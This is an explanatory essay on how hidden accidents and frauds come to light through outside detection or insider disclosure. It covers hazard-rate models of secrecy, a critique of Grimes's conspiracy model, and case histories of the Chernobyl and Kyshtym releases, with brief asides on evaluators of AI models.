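# How concealed disasters are discovered: outside detection compared with insider disclosure

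## What it means for a concealed harm to be discovered

A concealed harm is an accident, a crime or a lasting danger that the organisation responsible hides from the public, and often from the people harmed. Some are discovered when someone outside the organisation measures something unusual, others when an insider talks. Nuclear accidents, industrial frauds and medical scandals have been discovered in both ways, and the question of how concealed harms are discovered now also arises for companies that build AI systems.

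A concealed harm can take days or decades to be discovered. The explosion of a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl on the night of 25–26 April 1986 stayed secret for about two days. On the morning of 28 April, radioactivity from the reactor set off gate monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden as employees left after crossing open ground, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The Soviet Union confirmed the explosion that evening, according to the Swedish geological survey's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for forty years, until a former employee took the story to a reporter.

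Part of the difference is physical, since radioactive dust drifts across borders and sets off radiation alarms. The rest depends on who could have known about the harm and what each of them could prove.

### Three routes

In an invented case, the manager of a riverside metal-plating works wants to save money on treating rinse water that contains chromium. One January, the manager orders a fitter to install a bypass pipe that releases the water into the river untreated at night, and tells nobody outside the works.

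External detection is discovery by someone who has no access to the organisation responsible and relies on effects visible outside it. An angler who finds dead fish downstream of a factory is an external detector, and so is a county chemist who finds chromium in the water. Victim detection is external detection in which the harmed party notices first, as when a farmer's cattle fall ill after drinking from the river.

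Insider disclosure occurs when someone who knows of the harm through their work or position in the organisation responsible, including a defector, reveals it without the organisation's permission. The law may still permit or even require the disclosure. The information must also leave the organisation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, separately defines reports within an organisation, reports to the authorities and disclosures to the public. If the fitter complains to the manager and the manager takes it no further, the fitter has made an internal report, and people along the river have learned nothing.

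Self-disclosure covers every case in which the organisation responsible reports the harm itself, early or late, willingly or under pressure. Prosecutors and regulators define it more narrowly because they reward it. On 10 March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that, outside antitrust cases and absent certain aggravating circumstances, it will decline to prosecute companies that voluntarily disclose their misconduct, cooperate and put things right. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026), a disclosure is voluntary only if, among other conditions, the department did not already know of the misconduct and the company came forward before there was "an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation". The US Environmental Protection Agency sets a similar condition for reducing penalties, requiring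 the polluter to report before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway, through its own investigation or a third party's tip.

These rules keep companies from claiming credit for a confession that somebody else forced. The wide definition is more practical for a history of how secrets end, because an organisation's motive for speaking is often impossible to establish afterwards. But the pressure still matters, because if the plating works owns up the day after the chemist telephones, it has disclosed the harm itself in response to an outsider's discovery.

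### People who are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, pays awards to whistleblowers for information based on either "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis". Its rule, in the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, defines independent knowledge as facts that do not come from public sources. Independent analysis is a person's own examination of information that may be entirely public but reveals something not generally known. A whistleblower in the SEC's sense therefore need not be an insider, so the number of whistleblower awards does not show how many insiders disclosed something.

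The SEC's distinction also suggests classifying borderline cases by what the person's knowledge is based on and how it left the organisation.

Suppose an emigrant arrives in another country with a story about deaths near a closed factory. If the emigrant saw the funerals, or lived in the district that police sealed off, the story is external detection by a witness, because it rests on effects visible outside the factory. If a cousin who worked there described the accident over dinner, the story is insider disclosure at second hand, because the cousin made the unauthorised revelation and the emigrant passed it on. The SEC also accepts second-hand knowledge, since its rule allows independent knowledge to come from "communications" in business or social life. Such knowledge is weaker evidence, because the emigrant can answer few questions about what happened inside and the cousin may be out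 of reach.

Victims are usually outsiders, but a victim who works for the organisation is an insider. A plater who develops skin ulcers from chromium learns of the harm through the job, so if the plater goes to a newspaper, that counts as insider disclosure. A farmer whose cattle fall sick is an outsider because the farmer didn't learn of the harm by working for the organisation.

A paid auditor has access that ordinary outsiders lack, but only because the client granted it. If the auditor finds the bypass pipe and the works publishes the finding, the works has disclosed it. If the auditor goes to the authorities without the client's permission, the auditor is acting as an insider. European Union law treats such people in much the same way. It protects the self-employed, shareholders, staff of contractors and suppliers, former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment.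 All of them have a work connection through which the organisation could retaliate against them, and this is a useful criterion for identifying an insider.

The SEC is more cautious about auditors, and normally gives no award for what people learn as internal auditors, as outside accountants on an audit that securities law requires, or as investigators whom the company hired to look into possible violations. It makes an exception if the auditor reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Another exception applies once 120 days have passed since the auditor took the matter to the company's audit committee, its chief legal or compliance officer, or a supervisor. Presumably the SEC wants companies to be able to hire people to look for problems without those people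 rushing to report to the SEC. But this means the people best placed to find a concealed harm may have good reason to wait four months before reporting it to the SEC.

An outside evaluator whom an AI company invites to test a model before release is in the same position as an auditor. A finding that depends on internal records or on a model the public cannot use does not count as external detection, even if the evaluator works for another organization. Publishing such a finding with the company's agreement is a form of self-disclosure, while publishing it against the company's wishes is insider disclosure. The same evaluator is an outsider when testing a product that anyone can buy. A single evaluation can contain both kinds of finding, in which case each needs to be classified separately.

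### Four steps from event to public knowledge

Discovery is rarely one act. It usually takes four steps:

1. Somebody notices a trace, which is an effect of the hidden event that people can observe outside the organisation responsible.
2. Somebody attributes the trace, that is, ties it to a particular source.
3. Somebody obtains confirmation: evidence or an admission that settles what happened and what those responsible knew.
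4. Somebody tells the public.

Four people could each say that they discovered the pollution in the river. The angler sees dead fish in March, 26 months after the fitter installed the pipe. In June, after sampling above and below every outfall, the chemist traces the chromium to the works. The fitter hands over a copy of the manager's written order in September, and a newspaper reporter publishes the story in November.

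The historian of science Thomas Kuhn met the same difficulty with oxygen. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* (1962), he writes that at least three chemists have a claim to its discovery. Carl Scheele prepared a fairly pure sample but published too late to influence anyone. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, then in 1775 for a kind of common air. Antoine Lavoisier also took it for air in 1775, though a purer form, and by 1777 had concluded that it was a distinct gas. Kuhn explains that discovery "involves recognizing both that something is and what it is", so it takes time and often more than one person. He thought it a mistake to look for a single discoverer and a single moment.

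Schindler's *Scientific Discovery* defends most of Kuhn's account but holds that historians can still say who observed a thing and who understood it. His example is the striped pattern of magnetism on the Pacific floor. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff had detected it by 1958 but could not explain it. Fred Vine, Drummond Matthews and Lawrence Morley, who had no part in detecting it, explained it in 1963. With concealed harms, too, naming the angler and the chemist separately is more accurate than choosing between them.

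Kuhn's cases also help explain why traces go unnoticed. Priestley and Lavoisier both tested their gas by mixing it with a fixed quantity of nitric oxide, a procedure chemists had worked out for ordinary air. The result was close to what ordinary air would give, so they identified the gas as air. An inspector who tests the river only for the substances on the works' permit will miss the chromium in the same way. People who have prepared for the right kind of event can recognize it almost immediately. Forsmark had radiation monitors at its gate because its operators expected radiation to be a hazard, even if they did not expect it to come from outside the plant.

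Victims may not recognise that they have been harmed. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path from injury to legal dispute into "naming", when people recognise that an experience has injured them, "blaming", when they hold somebody responsible, and "claiming", when they ask that party for a remedy. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argued that most injuries that never become disputes drop out at these early stages, and suggested that naming may be the critical one. They also noted that whoever caused an injury may manipulate the information that would let victims recognise it.

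Naming corresponds to noticing a trace, and blaming corresponds to attribution. The scheme of naming, blaming and claiming has no counterpart to confirmation, because a person can blame and claim and still be wrong. A farmer may blame a plating works for poison that came from a tannery upstream. Concealed harms need confirmation because the organisation responsible will usually deny the charge and holds most of the records.

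The steps can also happen out of order. The fitter knew about the pipe from the first day, without needing dead fish as a clue, and could have gone to the newspaper that January with documents providing both attribution and confirmation. This is an insider's great advantage, but an insider without documents brings only an allegation, and a sceptical editor may print nothing until a chemist has found chromium in the river. Discovery often depends on both an outsider's measurement and an insider's testimony, which is one reason why sorting whole cases into "detected" and "leaked" loses so much information.

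### Concealment and ignorance

Some harms are unknown to the public because nobody knows about them, but a concealed harm is kept secret. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in a passage reproduced in Lee's *Bok*, defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking "information about it or evidence of it" from reaching that person. A confidentiality agreement hinders insider disclosure by blocking information that the fitter might pass on, and discharging at night hinders outside detection by blocking evidence that the angler might see. Bok adds that secrets, unlike lies, do not all need justification. The works may properly guard its plating recipe, but such ordinary secrecy makes the concealment of harm harder to spot.

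A harm is a secret in Bok's sense only if someone intends to conceal it. Suppose the works has no bypass and an old pipe has cracked underground. The river is just as poisoned, but nobody at the works knows, so no insider can disclose anything. The leak can be discovered only if someone outside notices or the works finds it through its own checks. This distinction matters for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites, because an agent can do damage that no employee of its developer has seen.

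The point at which ignorance becomes concealment is harder to fix. Under the EPA's policy, a facility has discovered a violation as soon as any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one has occurred or may have occurred. The facility then has 21 days to report it in writing. If a technician sees green water seeping from the bank, the 21 days begin even if the director has heard nothing. This rule is sensible for penalties but too strict as a test of concealment, because a technician who hasn't shared a suspicion hasn't deliberately hidden anything. It is better to establish both when anyone inside first knew and when someone with authority chose to keep the harm quiet. There may be months of confusion between those dates that outsiders can't distinguish from a cover-up.

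A manager who stops waste water sampling for fear of the results falls between concealment and an honest mistake. Strictly, the manager does not know of a leak, but has intentionally prevented evidence of one from being collected, which is much closer to concealment. The EPA sets its penalties to discourage this. A company that meets all the agency's conditions for leniency avoids the entire penalty based on the seriousness of the offence, but the reduction is only 75 per cent if it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic search.

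Confirming a concealed harm therefore requires evidence both that the harm occurred and that someone knowingly hid it. Water samples can establish that the works released chromium. They provide little evidence of what the manager knew, although a discharge that happens only at night suggests that he or she did know. Evidence of knowledge and intent usually has to come from documents, testimony or an admission from inside the organisation.

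### The questions to ask of every case

The same four questions apply whether the organisation is a government, a car maker or an AI company.

- Who was first to notice? Employees who knew and kept quiet do not count, or the answer in every cover-up would be the people who ordered it.
- Who was first to attribute the trace to its source? A correct guess and a demonstration may be years apart, and then both dates belong in the answer.
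- What was the source of confirmation? The event and the knowledge of those responsible may have different sources, such as a laboratory for one and a leaked memorandum for the other.
- How long was the discovery lag, the time between the event and public knowledge of it? For a harm that continues, the count runs from its beginning. A regulator or an intelligence service that learns the truth and keeps it does not stop the clock.

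The lag for the bypass pipe was 34 months. It took 26 months for anyone outside to notice a dead fish, three for attribution, three for confirmation, and two more for the newspaper. Better chemistry could have saved a few weeks in the summer, whereas a routine chromium test downstream, or a fitter willing to speak in the first year, could have saved two years. The lag can't be measured for a works whose pipe nobody has found. This is the simplest form of the selection effect, the bias from being able to study only secrets that came out.

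## Models of how long a secret lasts and who ends it

The plating works kept its bypass pipe secret for 34 months, but the secret might have come out sooner if the fitter had talked in the first spring, or later if the angler had fished somewhere else. Models of secrecy represent this uncertainty with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that somebody breaks a secret that has lasted until then. If the hazard rate stays at h per year, the probability that a secret lasts t years is exp(−ht), and half of all such secrets come out within ln 2/h years, or roughly 0.69/h. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, half come out within 6.9 years.

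### A model of insiders who talk

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, calculated whether a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He assumed that N people know the secret, that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any given year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak ends it.

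One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them lets the secret out is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as the yearly hazard rate, which makes the chance of exposure within t years

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

When N times p is small, the hazard rate is almost exactly Np, so twice as many people means about half the median survival.

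Estimating p is the hard part. Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study; and unsound forensic work at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998 after writing hundreds of letters about it to superiors. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved the formula for p.

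| Case | People counted as knowing | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes then used the lowest value, about 4 in a million, to give the conspirators the best possible chance. With 1,000 people, the hazard rate is 0.41 per cent a year and the secret's median survival is about 170 years. With 5,000 people, the median is 34 years.

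These are long times, yet Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". He based this on how many people could share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure to 5 per cent, which for a period of ten years is 1,257. But a group of that size would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping its secret for the whole decade, so the result does not show that its conspiracy is untenable. The model provides much stronger evidence against very large conspiracies. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 had known of a hoax, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 per cent in 3.7 years.

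### Problems with the formula and the estimate

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader found a mistake in it. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, and his curves showed the chance of exposure rising for some decades and then falling. On the journal's website, a commenter, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes replied the same day that the point was useful. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for a changing number of people with one that adds up the hazard over time:

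L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds).

The original formula still holds when N is constant, as it was in the paper's main results.

The formula has another flaw, which matters only for very large groups. It treats a yearly probability as a rate, and since a probability cannot exceed one, the median can never fall below 0.69 years, however many people know the secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the same formula in weeks and obtained a median of 11 weeks for a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees. The yearly version gives about 37 weeks for the same people and the same p. The product Np gives about ten weeks in either unit, so it is the better hazard rate.

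The estimate of p is a bigger problem. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general value from three cases when one gave a figure more than 50 times the other two. Chris Bauch, the paper's handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. But the true value could be lower still. A secret with a median survival of 30 years has a 13 per cent chance of coming out within six years, and anyone who took those six years as typical would overestimate p.

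The counts of people who knew are also doubtful. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes acknowledged this and argued that a high count favours the conspirators by making p smaller. That is true only if later users of p count people just as generously. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the estimate of p rises to 409 in a million, and the median lifetime of a secret that 1,000 people actually know drops from 170 years to about two.

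In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) criticised the count for the moon landing on similar grounds, suggesting that perhaps only a few hundred people could have revealed a hoax. With 300 people and Grimes's lowest p, the median would be about 565 years. Hagen also objected to timing the Tuskegee study from 1947, when penicillin was available, although the deception had begun in 1932. Using all 40 years would reduce p for that case to 2.6 in a million, the lowest of the three, and raise the median for 1,000 people to about 266 years.

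Hagen also objects to the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed information about its surveillance. Little changed until Snowden produced proof. The p that Grimes estimated is therefore the chance that someone talks and convinces the public, which may be far smaller than the chance that someone talks.

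### What exposed secrets reveal about hidden ones

All three secrets that Grimes used to estimate p came out, so selection may have made his estimate too high. Grimes conceded this possibility but thought his generous assumptions outweighed it, because even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is famous because it came out, so that example is subject to the same selection effect.

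If 100 secrets have a hazard rate of 20 per cent a year and another 100 have a rate of 1 per cent, about 86 of the first group and 10 of the second will have come out after ten years. The average hazard rate of the 96 exposed secrets is 18 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for all 200. Most of the secrets still hidden are from the 1 per cent group, and a researcher who studied only exposed cases would see few secrets of this kind.

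Discovered secrets can also be longer-lived than average. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, modelled cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, and suggested that the analysis could apply to other illegal conspiracies. In each period of the model, a cartel may collapse by itself or the authorities may catch it. If every cartel faces the same chances, discovered cartels last as long on average as cartels in general, because the authorities in effect draw a random sample. If cartels differ only in how easily the authorities can find them, the discovered ones are shorter-lived than average, as in the example of the 200 secrets. If they differ only in how easily they collapse, the discovered ones are longer-lived, because fragile cartels often collapse before anyone can catch them.

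Harrington and Wei found that estimating how long cartels last from discovered cartels alone produced a modest bias. The durations of discovered cartels can't show how many others escape discovery. Many studies had assumed that the authorities have about a 15 per cent chance of catching a cartel each year, but that figure measured the chance that a cartel ends, whether it is caught or collapses. It is compatible with the authorities catching nearly every cartel or almost none. Like a cartel that collapses before it is caught, a concealed accident may escape discovery because its traces fade and the people who knew about it die. Case histories of exposed accidents can't show how often this happens.

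### Adding outsiders to the model

Grimes deliberately left external detection out of his model, which was reasonable for his purpose because outsiders could only make a large conspiracy more likely to fail. They would have mattered to a faked moon landing. Hagen cites Ted Goertzel's observation that Soviet astronomers tracked the mission, and adds that some of those watching would have had a strong interest in exposing a hoax.

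In his later paper, Grimes again excluded outsiders, though he suggested that a fuller model could include them. He also responded to the objection that conspirators can restrict a secret to a few people within an organisation. He argued that this cannot work for a scientific fraud because other scientists would check the claims independently. The argument is good, but it relies on external detection. A virologist who finds signs of fraud in another laboratory's published data has not leaked anything, and belongs in the model as a possible discoverer rather than as one of the N people keeping the secret.

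A two-route model can treat insiders and outsiders separately. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers. Insiders end the secret at a rate of Np a year, where N is the number of insiders and p is each one's yearly chance of revealing it convincingly. Outsiders end it at a rate of e a year, which covers noticing the trace, attributing it and persuading the public. For simplicity, the model omits self-disclosure, which would need a third rate.

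If the two routes are independent, their rates add up:

- Total hazard rate = e + Np
- Share of secrets that outsiders end = e/(e + Np)
- Median discovery lag = ln 2/(e + Np)

At every moment while the secret lasts, the odds that an outsider rather than an insider will end it are e to Np. Both rates are constant, so the same odds apply over the secret's whole life, which gives the formula for the share.

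Suppose that 100 insiders each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of revealing the secret, so that Np is 0.10. If the harm leaves a strong trace, with e at 0.30, outsiders discover it in 75 per cent of cases and the median lag is 1.7 years. If the trace is weak, with e at 0.02, outsiders discover it in only 17 per cent of cases and the median lag is 5.8 years. The median lag would be 6.9 years without outside detection, so a weak trace shortens it only slightly.

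These results depend heavily on p. The 0.1 per cent used above is about four times Grimes's highest estimate and nearly 250 times the lowest. The following results use those estimates instead, still with 100 insiders.

| Yearly p for each insider | Strong trace: share found by outsiders | Strong trace: median lag | Weak trace: share found by outsiders | Weak trace: median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
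| 0.1% (invented) | 75% | 1.7 years | 17% | 5.8 years |
| 0.0245% (FBI forensics) | 92% | 2.1 years | 45% | 15.6 years |
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 99.9% | 2.3 years | 98% | 34 years |

If a harm leaves a strong trace, outsiders are more likely to discover it, whichever value of p is right. If the trace is weak, the discoverers range from mostly insiders to almost entirely outsiders, depending on p. The bottom row probably understates the insiders' share, because Grimes obtained that value of p by counting the agency's whole staff, while all 100 people in this example know the secret. But nobody has a reliable p for people who know the secret, so the model can't show who would discover a harm that leaves little trace.

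Outside detection and insider disclosure are equally likely when the number of insiders, N, equals e/p. If p is 0.1 per cent per insider, that number is 20 for the weak trace and 300 for the strong one.

Many traces also fade, but the model holds e constant. Suppose the strong trace disappears after a year, as pollution might when a river flushes it away. Adding up the hazard over time, as in Grimes's correction, shows that outsiders discover the harm in 25 per cent of cases instead of 75. The median lag increases from 1.7 years to 3.9, because after the first year only insiders can reveal the secret.

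### When one discovery route affects the other

The model also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, but insiders watch what happens to one another. Hagen reports that Drake was prosecuted after speaking to a newspaper reporter. Colleagues who see such a prosecution may decide to keep quiet. Harsher treatment can have the opposite effect. Grimes thought that conspirators who rapidly removed people who knew the secret would probably cause panic among the rest. If each remaining person's chance of talking rises in proportion as the group shrinks, Np stays the same and the removals do not make a leak less likely.

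Outside suspicion can prompt insiders to talk, because it makes their story easier to believe and may lead them to expect that the secret will come out anyway. Harrington and Wei describe a similar effect among cartels. Many competition authorities offer leniency to firms that confess, but a firm in a working cartel gives up future profits by confessing. Once the cartel has collapsed, the firm has no such profits to lose and is more likely to come forward.

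This effect can be large. In the weak-trace example, 100 insiders each talk at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and outsiders prove the harm at a rate of 0.02 a year. If outsiders also become suspicious at a rate of 0.20 a year, and their suspicion makes each insider ten times as likely to talk, the median lag falls from 5.8 years to 2.9. The share of secrets ended by insiders rises from 83 to 93 per cent. But in 69 per cent of cases an outsider suspected or proved the harm before any insider talked, so a count of who finally revealed the secrets would greatly understate the role of outsiders.

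This sequence can be hard to see in official records. Harrington and Wei give the example of a customer whose complaint frightens the firms into ending their cartel before the authorities open a formal investigation. The file then suggests that the cartel collapsed by itself and was discovered afterwards, even though the customer had discovered it before it collapsed.

Outside suspicion can hinder discovery by warning the organisation responsible. The organisation may then destroy records or restrict the secret to fewer people, which makes it less likely that an insider will come forward with proof.

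A leak can in turn help outsiders work out where to look. An anonymous letter about the bypass pipe would lead the chemist to sample the right outfall at night. If the letter raised e from 0.02 to 0.30, the median remaining wait would fall from 5.8 years to 1.7. The chemist would then supply the proof, and might never learn who wrote the letter.

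## Radiation that crossed borders: Chernobyl, Kyshtym and the 2017 ruthenium cloud

Radioactive dust is a nearly ideal strong trace. Instruments can measure amounts far too small to hurt anyone, and the dust's composition gives information about its origin. Even so, three releases in the Soviet Union and Russia had very different histories. The Chernobyl accident became public in less than three days, while a 1957 explosion in the Urals took about two decades. Nobody has yet admitted responsibility for a cloud of ruthenium that crossed Europe in 2017.

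### Chernobyl: from the explosion to the alarm

The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. local time on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the wind carried the radioactive cloud north-west over the Baltic Sea, according to *The Chernobyl accident* (Persson, Rodhe and De Geer, 1986). Thousands of people near the plant soon knew that something was wrong. Fire services sent 186 firefighters that night, and the authorities evacuated about 50,000 people on Sunday, according to *Accident and immediate consequences*, a chronology by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. But a teacher in Kiev, about 100 kilometres away, told UPI (1986) that most people had known nothing until the television news on Monday.

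Instruments abroad detected the cloud on Sunday, but staff attributed the readings to other causes. Sipponen (1988) describes two cases in Finland in *The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities*. At 3:50 p.m., a research station measured more radiation than its instrument could display, and staff blamed a malfunction. At 8:40 p.m., a military station at Kajaani recorded up to 0.1 milliroentgens an hour, exceeding the limit of 0.07 above which Finnish agencies had to alert one another. Nearby stations did not confirm the rise, so the military attributed it to a random fluctuation of the kind that melting snow often caused in spring.

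Polish scientists also measured high radiation levels on Sunday but kept quiet for fear of causing mass hysteria, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. In Sweden, levels at some automatic monitoring stations began to rise the same day, but the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection started to collect the stations' data systematically only on Monday morning, after Forsmark had raised the alarm. The first Finnish reading had come 16 hours before that alarm, so saving those hours would have required someone to take an unusual reading seriously, not better instruments.

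The alarm at Forsmark sounded shortly before 7 a.m. on Monday. Schmemann reported in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* that employees set it off as they arrived, while the radiation institute recorded that they were leaving. Either way, their shoes had picked up radioactive material from the ground outside.

Staff suspected their own reactors, but by 8 a.m. they had checked all three units and found nothing, according to a timeline from Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power. Karl-Erik Sandstedt, the plant's head of information, still told Swedish radio that a release had probably occurred, because "otherwise we cannot explain this radioactivity", according to the Kyiv Post. At 11 a.m. loudspeakers ordered everyone except essential staff to leave. In a separate Kyiv Post article, the sociologist Rolf Lidskog says about 800 people were sent away, though other accounts give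 600 or 700. Managers prepared to shut down one reactor and cut power sales to Norway.

Readings from elsewhere gradually ruled out Forsmark as the source, because a leak there could hardly have contaminated so many places at once. The Studsvik research centre, about 200 kilometres down the coast, also had abnormal radiation levels, and its managers at first thought that one of their own laboratories was leaking. Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had measured increases. In Uppsala, geologists from SGU took a spectrometer onto a roof and found radiation that natural sources could not explain.

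### How isotope ratios and back-trajectories work

Sweden's National Defence Research Institute ran a network of very sensitive air filters to check whether countries were obeying bans on nuclear tests. The defence institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15 p.m. and immediately analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. By about 1 p.m. it had told the radiation institute that there had been an accident at a reactor outside Sweden.

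Isotopes, forms of an element with different atomic masses, proved that the source was a reactor. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces hundreds of them. A bomb does this in an instant, but a reactor runs for months or years, so long-lived isotopes build up in its fuel while short-lived ones decay about as fast as they form. Caesium-134 is particularly useful for telling the two apart because it forms when caesium-133 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, and a bomb leaves almost no time for this to happen. Six weeks after the accident, caesium-134 on the ground in Sweden was about 0.6 times as radioactive as the caesium-137 there, a far higher ratio than bomb fallout would have.

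Isotope ratios can also date a release. Each isotope loses half its radioactivity in a fixed time, its half-life. Suppose that a long-lived isotope is R₀ times as radioactive as a short-lived one at the start. After a time t the ratio is

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(t/T_short − t/T_long),

where T_short and T_long are the two half-lives. Anyone who knows R₀ and measures R can solve for t. If the isotopes belong to the same element, the calculation works hundreds of kilometres away, because the wind dilutes both by about the same factor.

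Meteorologists trace where the air came from by calculating a back-trajectory. They start at the place and time of the measurement and follow the wind backwards. If the wind over Stockholm is blowing from the south-east at 10 metres a second, the air was 36 kilometres to the south-east an hour ago. They then look up the wind there at that hour, move the air back another step, and continue for as many days as they need. Errors accumulate, and winds differ with height, so the result is a corridor rather than a line. The back-trajectory alone doesn't show how far along the corridor the source lies.

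On 28 April the calculated corridor from Stockholm ran over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Five Soviet nuclear sites were possible sources: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. Christer Persson, a meteorologist at Sweden's weather institute, had made a similar calculation on his own initiative. He couldn't reach the radiation institute by telephone, so he faxed his calculation. The air force also collected samples at altitudes up to 12 kilometres, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a satellite with a nuclear reactor had fallen to Earth.

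### The denials and the announcement

A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for nuclear energy and asked them to explain the readings. The diplomat told Schmemann that all three said they had no explanation. The officials who answered may not have known about the accident, but the government had set up a commission on it two days earlier.

These denials also unsettled people in Sweden. Persson had not informed his superiors of what he was doing, and he told the Kyiv Post that he began to wonder whether he had made a mistake and caused a political crisis with a superpower.

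At 9 p.m. in Moscow (7 p.m. in Sweden), Soviet television broadcast a four-sentence statement. It said that an accident had damaged one of the reactors at Chernobyl, that measures were under way, that those affected were receiving aid, and that the government had set up a commission. According to Schmemann, the Soviet Union had never before officially disclosed a nuclear accident.

The discovery lag was just under 68 hours. About 40 hours passed before the first reading in Finland and another 16 before the alarm at Forsmark. Outsiders narrowed the source to five sites six hours later, and the announcement came six hours after that. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, insisted in May that there had been no cover-up and that the government had released reliable data as soon as it received them. But the government had evacuated the area around the plant a day before telling anyone else. The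 timing suggests Swedish questions brought the announcement forward, though nobody can say how long Moscow would otherwise have waited.

### What the fallout could not reveal about Chernobyl

The Soviet statement narrowed the five possible sites to one. On 29 April, American satellite photographs showed that an explosion had blown the roof off the reactor building. Satellite images also led the press to report, wrongly, that a second reactor was on fire.

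Casualties were harder to establish. Western diplomats feared a high death toll, but nobody abroad could immediately assess the number independently (Christensen 1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*). Two days later the Soviet government announced that two people had died and 197 had gone to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit 197 Injuries, Claim Crisis Is Controlled*. These figures were much closer to the truth than the reports of mass casualties then circulating in the West. The explosion killed two workers on the night of the accident, and acute radiation sickness killed 28 more people within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

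Information about the cause had to come mainly from inside the Soviet Union, and the first official explanation was incomplete. In an August 1986 report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the government blamed carelessness, mismanagement and violations of safety rules. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, now attributes the accident to a flawed reactor design and inadequately trained staff. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation that presented the report, killed himself in 1988. In the memoirs he left, he wrote that he had wanted to study the safety problems of this type of reactor, but people who said there were none had opposed him.

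Outside measurements may still help explain the Chernobyl accident. Lars-Erik De Geer, who helped analyse how the cloud reached Sweden, later studied xenon isotopes detected at Cherepovets, a Russian city far from the main path of the fallout. According to The Chemical Engineer's *New theory could re-write Chernobyl history*, he and his colleagues argued that the isotopes came from a nuclear explosion that preceded the rupture of the reactor. The usual account is that steam caused the explosion.

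### Kyshtym: fallout that stayed inside the country

The weather helped expose the Chernobyl accident. No rain fell between the plant and the Nordic countries in the first few days, so the cloud still held much of its radioactive material when it reached them, according to *A look back at history*, an account by NILU, Norway's air research institute. The earlier Soviet accident at Kyshtym left no such evidence abroad.

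On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a nuclear complex near Kyshtym in the Urals. The contamination spread north-east, further into the Soviet Union. The authorities moved about 600 people within ten days and about 10,180 within 18 months, and took more than 1,000 square kilometres out of farming, according to the *Database of radiological incidents and related events* (Johnston's Archive). Weapons tests were spreading fallout around the world in those years, so foreign laboratories would have had trouble recognising a small amount from Mayak.

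Press reports of an accident at Kyshtym appeared abroad from 1958 but attracted little attention. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist exiled in Britain, wrote about it, and many Western experts doubted him. Medvedev then gathered evidence from papers by Soviet ecologists, who had reported radioactive contamination in the region's lakes and streams while researching other subjects. A biologist who studies how fish absorb radioactive material has to report how much of it is in the water, even without explaining how it got there.

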